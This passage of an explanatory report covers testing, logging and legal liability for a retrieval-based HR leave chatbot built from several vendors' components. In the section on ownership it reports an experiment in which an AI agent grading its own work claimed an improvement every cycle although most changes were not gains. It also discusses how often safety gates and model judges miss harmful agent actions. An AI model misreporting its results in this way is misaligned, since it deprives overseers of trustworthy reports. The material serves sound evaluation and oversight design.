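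The guarantees are narrow so that a program can test most of them. Two people could disagree about whether a chunk makes sense on its own, although guaranteeing that every chunk does would be closer to what the employer wants. Jarmak's agent system requires each acceptance criterion to name a command to run and the result that counts as a pass, and it rejects any criterion that requires only that a result "works correctly". Even then, a test program can report success after running no tests, so the chunker's test should also report how many chunks it checked.

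Narrow guarantees miss some failures. For example, a chunk that begins "Parental leave: They receive 8 weeks" would pass the chunker's test because it has its heading, but it doesn't identify who "they" are. The team would need a whole-pipeline test to find the problem, and could then add a clause to the contract to cover it.

A contract also has to apply everywhere the component runs. Dubey's *Seer fixes Seer* describes a February 2026 outage at Sentry, which makes error-tracking software. Sentry's AI tool sent requests to a Google model in several European regions and temporarily dropped any region that failed six times in a short period. It was never supposed to drop the region where Sentry had paid for guaranteed capacity. The engineers had enforced this rule in the US version but forgot to add it to the European one.

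When Google's service faltered, the tool dropped the region where Sentry had guaranteed capacity, overloaded the others and then dropped them too. Between 80% and 90% of summary requests failed, although Sentry had been using only about 12% of its guaranteed capacity. The bug had gone unnoticed for months. An employer with handbooks for two countries could make a similar mistake by running the chunker's test on only one handbook.

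### A test plan for the six components

The thresholds and job titles below are illustrative.

| Component | Contract | Test | Source of the correct answer | Owner | Release condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunker | Keeps sentences whole and adds headings | A program compares every chunk with the handbook | The handbook | Data engineer | No lost sentences or missing headings |
| Retriever | Returns every necessary chunk among its ten | Questions with known necessary chunks | Personnel staff mark the chunks | Search engineer | Recall of at least 95%, and no lower than the current version's |
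| Ranker | Keeps every necessary chunk that it receives | The same questions, with the retriever's real output | The same marked chunks | Search engineer | Keeps at least 98% of the necessary chunks it receives |
| System prompt | Gives instructions that do not conflict, and requires a warning about possible exceptions | Answerable, unanswerable and borderline questions, before and after each change | Personnel staff decide which replies are acceptable | Manager in charge of the chatbot | No new failures with the model in use |
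| Model | Answers correctly from sufficient chunks and otherwise declines | Fixed prompt and chunks | Personnel staff write the answers | Engineer who selects the model | No wrong leave entitlement in 300 cases |
| Post-processor | Blocks unsupported or incomplete answers and preserves correct ones | Correct answers mixed with deliberately altered ones | The tester knows which answers are altered | Safety engineer | Approves none of 300 bad answers and blocks at most 2% of correct ones |

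The chunker's test takes the least work because it needs no human judgment and covers every chunk. Most of the other tests depend on the personnel department. Naveed and colleagues point out that experts' reference answers are expensive and must be redone by the experts whenever the documents change. Software can generate test questions and answers, but experts still have to validate them. Linking each reference answer to the handbook section it depends on would limit the work, since a change to one section would affect only the answers linked to it.

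### How many cases a test needs

If a pipeline fails on a share *p* of cases and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean test is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

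*p* ≈ 3/*n*

| Cases without a failure | Failure rate supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |
| 3,000 | Below about 0.1% |

A pipeline with a failure rate above 1% would have less than a 5% chance of passing a 300-case test without a failure. A clean result is therefore evidence against a higher rate, but it does not establish that the rate is 1%.

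If the test finds one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 cases. After repairing that failure, the team needs new test cases to get back to 1%, because the repair may work only on the original ones.

A no-failure condition also rejects many good pipelines. One with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing all 300 cases. Grading errors make this worse. If an automatic grader wrongly fails 1% of correct answers, even a perfect pipeline has only about a 5% chance of a clean result. Jarmak notes that the problem grows with the number of cases and repeated runs, so someone has to review each reported failure. The opposite grading error is harder to notice. If the grader passes a fifth of the real failures, a clean result on 300 cases supports a failure rate below 1.25% instead of 1%.

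The test cases have to be independent. Ten rewordings of each of 30 questions make 300 cases, but if the pipeline always gets all ten rewordings of a question right or all ten wrong, the 300 cases provide no more information than 30 would.

The test questions also have to represent the people the employer wants to protect. If 5% of questions come from part-time staff, a random sample of 300 contains about 15 of theirs. Even if none of those 15 fail, the failure rate for part-time staff could be as high as 18%. To promise them a rate below 1%, the employer needs about 300 of their questions, again with no failures.

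Safety checks that miss nothing in one test collection may still miss harmful actions in another. In Yang's study of safety gates, every pairing of the rule layer with one language-model judge stopped all 129 harmful actions in the collection that the project had used to tune the rules. That would support a joint miss rate below about 2.3% for similar actions. On 87 harmful cloud and infrastructure actions, the same pairings missed one to seven (up to 8%), depending on the judge and on how Yang counted escalations to a person.

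A deployment may never produce enough cases to measure very rare failures. Supporting the claim that a failure occurs at most once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 cases without one. Jarmak argues that an AI system's own record cannot justify giving it more autonomy when assessing the risk of a rare, serious failure would take more observations than the deployment can supply. The employer could still send the riskiest questions to a person.

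#### Testing checks together

Suppose the post-processor uses two checks, and the employer wants at most 1% of wrong answers to get past both. Testing the checks together takes 300 wrong answers, and at least one check has to catch each of them. Testing each check separately on 30 wrong answers takes only 60 cases. If each check catches all 30, the results support a miss rate below 10% for each. Multiplying the two limits gives 1%, but this is valid only if the checks miss answers independently.

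Without that assumption, two low miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ only place the joint miss rate within a range:

0 ≤ joint miss rate ≤ the smaller of *p*₁ and *p*₂

Larger separate tests would measure *p*₁ and *p*₂ more precisely, but would provide no information about the overlap. The overlap can be large, as it was for pairs of language-model judges in Yang's study. In a joint test, the team runs both checks on the same cases and records each verdict, which measures both the overlap and the separate rates.

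Component tests are similarly inefficient for establishing the whole pipeline's failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 cases without a failure if the whole pipeline is tested, but at least 10,800 if its six components are tested separately. The upper limits on the components' failure rates can be added together even if their failures overlap, provided that each test reproduces conditions in the assembled pipeline. To keep the total below 1%, each component needs a limit of one sixth of 1%, which takes 1,800 cases without a failure. More cases are needed if all six limits must hold at once with 95% confidence.

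### Who owns what

Nobody in the test plan is responsible for the answer that the 15-hour employee receives. Someone must be, and that person needs the authority to set requirements for the whole pipeline, settle disputes between teams and switch the chatbot off. The manager who put the chatbot into service is the natural choice, but may not have that authority in practice. Jarmak recommends checking this authority before an incident, using the responsible person's own permissions instead of an administrator's. An approval queue in one of Jarmak's systems failed such a check because scripts could bypass it when some components were missing.

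Each interface between components needs an owner too. If two teams share an interface, each may assume the other has tested it. Jarmak warns against spreading accountability so widely that nobody owns a step they could stop.

Teams can still divide the work on an interface. The team that receives the output could write the test, because it knows what it needs, and the team that produces the output could run the test before each release, because its changes might break something. For example, the ranker's team would write the test for headings, and the chunker's team could not release a version that failed it. One named person on the ranker's team would keep the test up to date.

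If a single owner is responsible for everything, the component teams may stop looking beyond their own tests. Everyone can still be responsible for reporting problems, as long as one person is responsible for acting on each report.

The person who makes a change should not also decide whether it passed. Jarmak assigns the change, the test environment and the release to separate owners, and cites an experiment by Park and Choi in which an AI agent judged its own work over 54 cycles. The agent claimed an improvement every time, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. An engineer facing a deadline may also overrate their own work. A small company may not have enough staff to separate these roles, but it can use release software to block any version without a passing test record. If the test could not run, the release should wait, and the result should count as neither a pass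 nor a failure.

The documents also need an owner. In March 2026, Amazon said one of several recent outages on its shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far, and said the cause was unrelated to AI. But someone responsible for the wiki might have removed the outdated page. For the leave chatbot, responsibility for the documents belongs with the personnel department.

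### What a log must record

Naveed and colleagues collect logs without changing the pipeline's code, using existing tracing tools or a proxy between the pipeline and its outside services. These logs contain only calls to outside services, so the employer has to add records of the chunker's work and of anything the post-processor does internally.

| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
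|---|---|
| The original question, any rewritten or filtered version, the time and a run number | Whether a filter removed "15 hours a week" |
| The handbook version, and the chunker version behind each chunk | Whether the rule was outdated or the chunker split it badly |
| Every retrieved chunk with its score, including those that the ranker left out | Whether the retriever missed the exception or the ranker dropped it |
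| The exact system prompt, the settings, and the versions of the embedding model, index and ranker | How to rerun the case |
| The model requested, the model that answered and its reason for stopping | Whether the supplier substituted a model or the model refused |
| The draft answer and the displayed answer | Whether the post-processor changed the meaning |
| Each check's verdict, including errors and timeouts | Whether a check approved the answer or never ran |
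| The release's test results, the condition it had to meet and the person who approved it | What the owner knew at the time |

A test result applies only to the versions tested. Jarmak treats any modified version as a new candidate that needs a new verdict, and recommends recording the release condition before the test so nobody can relax it for a favoured version.

Logs of questions about leave may reveal pregnancies and illnesses, so the employer should restrict access to the logs and set a date for deleting them. A 30-day limit would be too short to preserve the evidence, because the employee may discover the error only when the leave ends after 8 weeks, perhaps months after asking the question.

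#### When a different model answers

Yang sent the test cases to each Claude judge in 112 batches. The requests for one judge named Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of the batches. Twelve of these followed a refusal, and two showed a change of version without a refusal. In the other 36, the change appeared only in a field that named the model behind each response.

The substitutions were uneven between the two collections. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in the cloud and infrastructure collection, but only 32% in the collection used to tune the rules. Comparing the judge's accuracy on the two collections would therefore partly mean comparing two models.

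Model versions can differ greatly. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a later run, and Yang attributes most of the gap to the version. But even two runs recorded as the same version, Sonnet 4.6, wrongly flagged 6 and 76 of 379 safe actions, so a log should also record how the pipeline presented each case to the model.

A model's name in a settings file may not identify a version. When Yang requested "deepseek-chat", deepseek-v4-flash answered all 1,638 calls.

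Yang does not explain why the Opus version changed, but suppliers do document some substitutions. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, safety checks can move a request from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8. The checks cover files and search results as well as the user's message, so a retrieved document could trigger the switch. Anthropic's own apps switch models by default, but API customers have to turn switching on. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which GPT-5.2 handles some requests to GPT-5.3-Codex that look like high-risk hacking.

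A refusal can also look like an ordinary answer. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when Claude Fable 5 declines a request, the API returns a normal response, not an error, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A pipeline that ignored this field might treat any returned text as an answer. Test scores can hide refusals too. *Fallbacks*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's guide to its testing software, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, just like a failure at the task. The software records both the requested model and the one that answered, and counts the substitutions in each test case.

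### Overlapping faults at Anthropic

When several faults occur at once, even a supplier with full access to its own systems can find them hard to separate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Changes on 25 and 26 August introduced two more faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. The other could remove the most probable next token from consideration. On 29 August, a routine change in how the servers shared their work made the routing error more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of the model's requests.

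A workaround that engineers added in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden that last fault. They removed it the following August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The bug's effects depended on unrelated operations and even on whether debugging tools were running. The same prompt could fail once and work the next time, so a single successful rerun would have been weak evidence that the fault was gone.

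The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to one cause. Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with the routine server change.

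A small test could easily have missed the routing error in its early weeks. With 0.8% of requests affected, a sample of 100 independent requests has a 45% chance of including no affected ones. The chance falls to 9% with 300 requests, but even a sample that includes an affected request may not reveal the error, because the answer may not be visibly worse. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

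For a company using Claude in a chatbot, all three faults were inside one component. The company might have seen in its logs that answers to the same prompt and chunks had become worse, which would have suggested that the chunker and ranker were not the cause. It could not have used those logs to tell the three faults apart.

#### The Claude Code faults of 2026

In the spring of 2026, users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March, it introduced a feature to delete old reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, the company added a line to the system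 prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

The deletion bug came from an interaction between the assistant's context handling, the API and the model's reasoning. It passed code reviews, component tests and end-to-end tests. It appeared only after a long idle period, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. A whole-pipeline test can detect an interaction bug only if the test recreates the conditions that trigger the bug.

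The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is hard to detect. If it meant a fall from 80% to 77% correct, a team that gave each version different questions would need about 2,900 questions per version for an 80% chance of detecting it. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces that number. Anthropic said it would run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and release riskier changes gradually.

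According to InfoQ (2026), staff had also been using builds of the program that differed from the public ones. One outsider, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but it closely matches the symptoms she reported. A deployer can keep session files like these itself.

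## Responsibility among the companies that supply the parts

Suppose the employer built the leave chatbot from other companies' products. The employer runs a vendor's chunking software on its own computers and pays for four online services: an embedding model; a database that stores, searches and ranks the chunks; a language model; and a filter that checks the answers. When an employee who works 15 hours a week asked about parental leave and read "16 weeks" instead of "8 weeks", each company could see only part of what happened.

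| Party | Could see | Could change | Could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The handbook, the question, the answer and, with good logs, everything that passed between the services | The handbook, the settings, the system prompt and the choice of suppliers | The inner workings of the online services |
| Chunker vendor | Its own code | Later versions of its software | The handbook, the question and the answer |
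| Embedding service | The text of every chunk and question | The embedding model | Which chunks reached the language model |
| Database company | The question, every chunk and the results of the search | The search and ranking methods | The answer |
| Model supplier | The system prompt, the question, five chunks and the draft answer | The model and its safety checks | The chunks that the ranker left out |
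| Filter supplier | The question, five chunks and the draft answer | The scoring method | The rest of the handbook |
| Employee | The question, the answer and the citation | Nothing | Everything else |

The entries are upper limits, because a service may receive text that its staff have no permission to read. The exception for part-time staff passed through the embedding service and the database, but the chunk containing it did not mention parental leave, so neither company had much reason to connect it with the question. Only the employer had the whole handbook section, the question and the answer. But the employer might not notice if a supplier replaced the model or changed the ranking method.

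CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, describes AI supply chains as often far more complex and changeable than the fixed roles in EU law.

### Compensation for a financial loss

The employee's loss is purely financial. Their leave ends after week 8 but the nursery place starts in week 17, so they need eight weeks of childcare at short notice. If that costs £3,600, and a place booked in time would have cost £2,400, the wrong answer cost them £1,200.

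*Moffatt v. Air Canada* concerned a loss of this kind. The Civil Resolution Tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. The customer had to show that the airline owed them a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that the customer reasonably relied on it, and that they lost money as a result.

The employee could probably establish most of these. An employer that offers a chatbot for questions about leave can expect its staff to rely on the answers, and "16 weeks" was misleading for someone who works 15 hours. The employer's best defence would be that it took reasonable care, and that defence would be stronger if its test record included questions from part-time staff.

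The amount the employee would get is less certain. The tribunal said it aimed to put Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement, but it awarded the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. The employee would get £1,200 under the tribunal's stated aim, but might get the value of eight more weeks of leave under the calculation it used.

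Air Canada was the only defendant, and Moffatt did not have to find out whether another company had supplied the chatbot. However, other courts do not have to follow a small-claims decision.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute, in AB 316. The bill completed the legislative process on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

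California's Civil Code section 1714.46 now bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. The rule therefore covers suppliers as well as deployers.

The section is not limited to physical injury, so it could apply to the employee's £1,200 if the case arose in California. But it only removes a defence, so the employee would still need a legal ground for the claim, such as negligent misrepresentation.

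The employer could still try to show that nobody could have foreseen the wrong answer, or that something else caused the loss. The full text in GovBuddy's *AB 316* also allows evidence about the comparative fault of other people and companies. The employer could therefore blame the chunker's vendor for supplying bad software, although it could not blame the model for acting on its own.

### Defective products in the European Union

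The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products, even if they were not negligent. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), a legal news item, notes that the directive's introductory text treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers.

The directive would not cover the employee's £1,200. It compensates people only for losses from death, personal injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data, and it excludes property and data used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, so an employee who became ill from the stress might have a claim, but one who only paid too much for childcare would not. The employee would have to rely on other national rights, which the directive leaves intact.

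Under a correction published in May 2026, the directive applies to products that companies first supply or put into service after 8 December 2026. EU countries have until 9 December to bring their national laws into line. The previous directive, from 1985, still governs older products, including a chatbot already in use.

#### An injury from the same fault

To see how the new directive divides responsibility, suppose the company also sells cleaning products and launches a new customer chatbot in 2027, built from the same parts. The instructions for a drain cleaner give the dose and, two paragraphs later, warn against mixing it with bleach. A customer asks how to clear a sink that already contains bleach. The chatbot gives the dose without the warning, and the customer inhales toxic gas, which costs them €60,000 in lost earnings and medical bills.

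The company is probably the manufacturer, because it assembled the chatbot and supplied it to customers, even if they paid nothing. It could still be the manufacturer if it had bought the chatbot finished, since a company that presents a product under its own name also counts as its manufacturer. If the chatbot carried another firm's name and the company had not substantially modified it, that firm would be the more likely target of a claim.

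The chunker's vendor is also liable if the company integrated the vendor's defective software into the chatbot and that software made the chatbot defective. For example, if a bug silently turned off a setting that keeps headings and warnings together, the customer could claim from the company, the vendor or both. But the vendor has a defence if its software worked as described and the company chose short chunks without headings. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the design of the whole product or from the product maker's instructions.

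The filter supplier's liability is less clear. When a product is meant to prevent damage, a court judging whether it is defective must consider whether it failed to do so. This could apply to a filter sold to stop dangerous advice. The supplier could argue that the filter never received the warning about bleach because the company designed the system that way.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it first supplied the product. It cannot use that defence if the defect was caused by software within its control, including an update. A model supplier could therefore remain responsible if it updated its online service after the sale and the update made its model ignore warnings.

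The directive does not apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If volunteers had written the chunker, the customer could not bring a claim against them under the directive, but the company would still be responsible for the chatbot it built.

#### Proof and shared liability

The customer must prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused an injury. The customer does not have to identify the faulty component to claim from the company.

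Once the customer has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link between the defect and the harm, or both, if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the customer shows that they are likely. The company can challenge any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

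When two companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can claim the full €60,000 from either one (joint and several liability). The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the other under national law (recourse). The directive does not set each company's share, so a court could consider how much each company contributed to the damage, who was at fault or what their contract says, depending on the country.

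An outsider's wrongdoing does not reduce the customer's claim. If someone had planted a page recommending bleach, and the chatbot was defective because anyone could add documents to its collection, the company would still owe the full amount. The customer's own fault could reduce that amount, for example if the customer had read a clear warning on the bottle.

### What suppliers must share under the AI Act

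Article 25 of the EU AI Act deals with information and assistance between companies and gives the injured person no right to compensation. In practice, it matters mostly for high-risk AI, a legal category that includes certain uses in employment, education and medical devices.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the article in July 2026. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of publicly available tools and components under a free, open-source licence are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose AI models are not.

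The amended article also covers a change of provider. Suppose a software firm sells a chatbot that explains handbooks, and an employer adapts it to approve or refuse leave. If that makes the system high-risk, the employer can become its legal provider. The software firm must then supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the employer access for testing. The firm can avoid this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

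Breaching either duty can now lead to fines, but neither duty applies yet. Under the amended dates, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, including those in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

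The original leave chatbot probably falls outside Article 25, because it only explains the handbook. A version that decided who could take leave would be more likely to count as high-risk.

Even then, a breach of the article would not by itself entitle the employee to £1,200. A breach could matter more if someone were physically injured, because under the product liability directive courts presume a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that type of damage. A court might therefore have to decide whether the relevant AI Act rule was such a requirement.

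### Google and Character.AI

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether, in the United States, a technology supplier can be directly liable to an injured person. Megan Garcia sued after her teenage son, who had used Character.AI's chatbots, took his own life. The defendants included Google as well as the company that ran the app.

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the others proceed, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. At this stage, the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that Google had done anything wrong.

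Under the Florida law that the judge applied, a component maker can be liable if its component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product, and that integration made the product defective and led to the harm. Selling a component that someone else later misuses does not satisfy either test.

Garcia alleged that Google was much more involved than it would be in an ordinary sale. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, describes how Character.AI's technology began inside Google. Google later licensed it, hired key engineers and provided cloud services. Garcia also alleged that Google played a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. Google told Law360 that the companies were entirely separate and that it had not created, designed or managed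 the app or any component of it.

The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial resolved this disagreement. The ruling shows that a claim against a supplier can survive an early challenge, but gives little guidance on how such a claim would end.

The supplier of an ordinary embedding service would be harder to sue in this way, because it sells the same service to thousands of customers and doesn't help design their systems. That could change if its engineers had chosen the chunk size and connected the parts for the employer.

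The leave case faces another obstacle because American product liability law generally does not compensate purely financial losses. The drain-cleaner injury would fit better, though the company might argue that the chatbot's answer was information, not a product. The Florida judge treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about the app's design, not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The injured customer would therefore have a stronger claim about software that separated a warning from its instructions than about the wording of the answer.

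### Deployer first, or suppliers too

One argument for holding the employer, as the deployer, liable first is that the injured employee knows its name but has probably never heard of the embedding service. Even engineers with full logs often blame the wrong component, so it would be unfair to make the employee identify the right one before receiving any money.

The deployer also chose and connected the parts, and it can switch the chatbot off. Burgess supports this view with the principle that nobody can make a promise on another party's behalf. The chunker's vendor can promise where its software will cut a document, but not that the model will understand the result. Burgess adds that a buyer can protect itself by accepting offers from several suppliers. That works better for rankers, which an employer could compare quite easily, than for models, because a second model might have the same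 weakness as the first.

The strongest reason to hold suppliers liable is that the deployer may be unable to pay. If the deployer is a small company that closes after the drain-cleaner accident, a customer who can claim only from that company gets nothing. Suppliers may also know about defects that no single deployer could discover. A filter company that receives complaints from fifty deployers can recognise a pattern and make one repair that protects them all.

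Hu and colleagues argue that in marketplaces for AI agents' tools, each company's rational choice is to spend nothing on testing how tools work together unless such tests are required. The tests benefit everyone, but whoever runs them bears the cost. Making only deployers liable would give them a reason to test their own combinations of tools, but it would give suppliers less reason to help.

Letting the injured person claim from the company that offered the chatbot, and from any supplier whose own component was defective, is better than making every supplier liable for every wrong answer. The embedding service cannot check the leave rules of each employer that uses it, and it would have to charge all its customers for risks that only some of them create. The EU directive broadly allows both claims for physical injuries when the deployer counts as the manufacturer. For financial losses like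 the employee's, liability still depends on national law, and the employer is the most realistic defendant.

### What contracts can shift

Companies can use contracts to decide which of them ultimately bears a loss. Suppose that in the drain-cleaner case the company and the chunker's vendor are both liable, and national law would assign the vendor one third of the €60,000. The table is based on the assumptions that the courts uphold the contract terms and that the customer claims from the company unless the company is insolvent.

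| Situation | Customer receives | Company finally pays | Vendor finally pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contract does not limit recourse | €60,000 | €40,000 | €20,000 |
| The contract caps the vendor's liability to the company at €5,000 | €60,000 | €55,000 | €5,000 |
| The vendor is a small software firm, and the company waived recourse | €60,000 | €60,000 | €0 |
| The company is insolvent | €60,000 | €0 | €60,000 |

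The European Union directive specifically protects the waiver in the third row, but only if the software supplier, counting any partner and linked companies, was a small or micro-enterprise when it first put the component on the market. A subsidiary of a large technology group would therefore not usually qualify.

The customer receives €60,000 in every row because the directive does not allow a contract to limit or exclude liability to the injured person. So the cap in the second row would not protect the vendor if the customer sued it directly, and a notice under the chatbot disclaiming all liability would not protect the company. A specific safety warning might still help the company, because courts consider a product's presentation and instructions when deciding whether it is defective.

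Contract terms may have more effect on claims outside the directive. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its tariff, but the defence failed because the airline did not give the tribunal the relevant text. The decision therefore leaves open whether a clear exclusion would have worked. For an employer, the answer would also depend on whether employment law allows it to exclude responsibility for what it tells its staff.

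Deployers can also use contracts to get information they could not otherwise obtain. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide to the amended AI Act, recommends terms on documentation, testing, logging, model updates, failure modes, audits and help after incidents. For the leave chatbot, the most useful terms would guarantee that chunks keep their headings and require suppliers to give notice before changing a model and to report known weaknesses in the filter.

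Such terms need to last long enough to cover later claims. Under the directive, an injured person has three years to sue from when they learned, or reasonably should have learned, of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right normally expires ten years after the product first went on the market or into service, or 25 years for some injuries that emerge slowly. If a supplier may delete its records after one year, the deployer could be left without the evidence it needs for recourse.

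A right of recourse also requires something to recover. In the original leave case, the chunker's vendor promised only pieces of a certain length and delivered them, so the employer would probably have to bear the £1,200 itself. Even with a better contract, suing the vendor could easily cost more than that.
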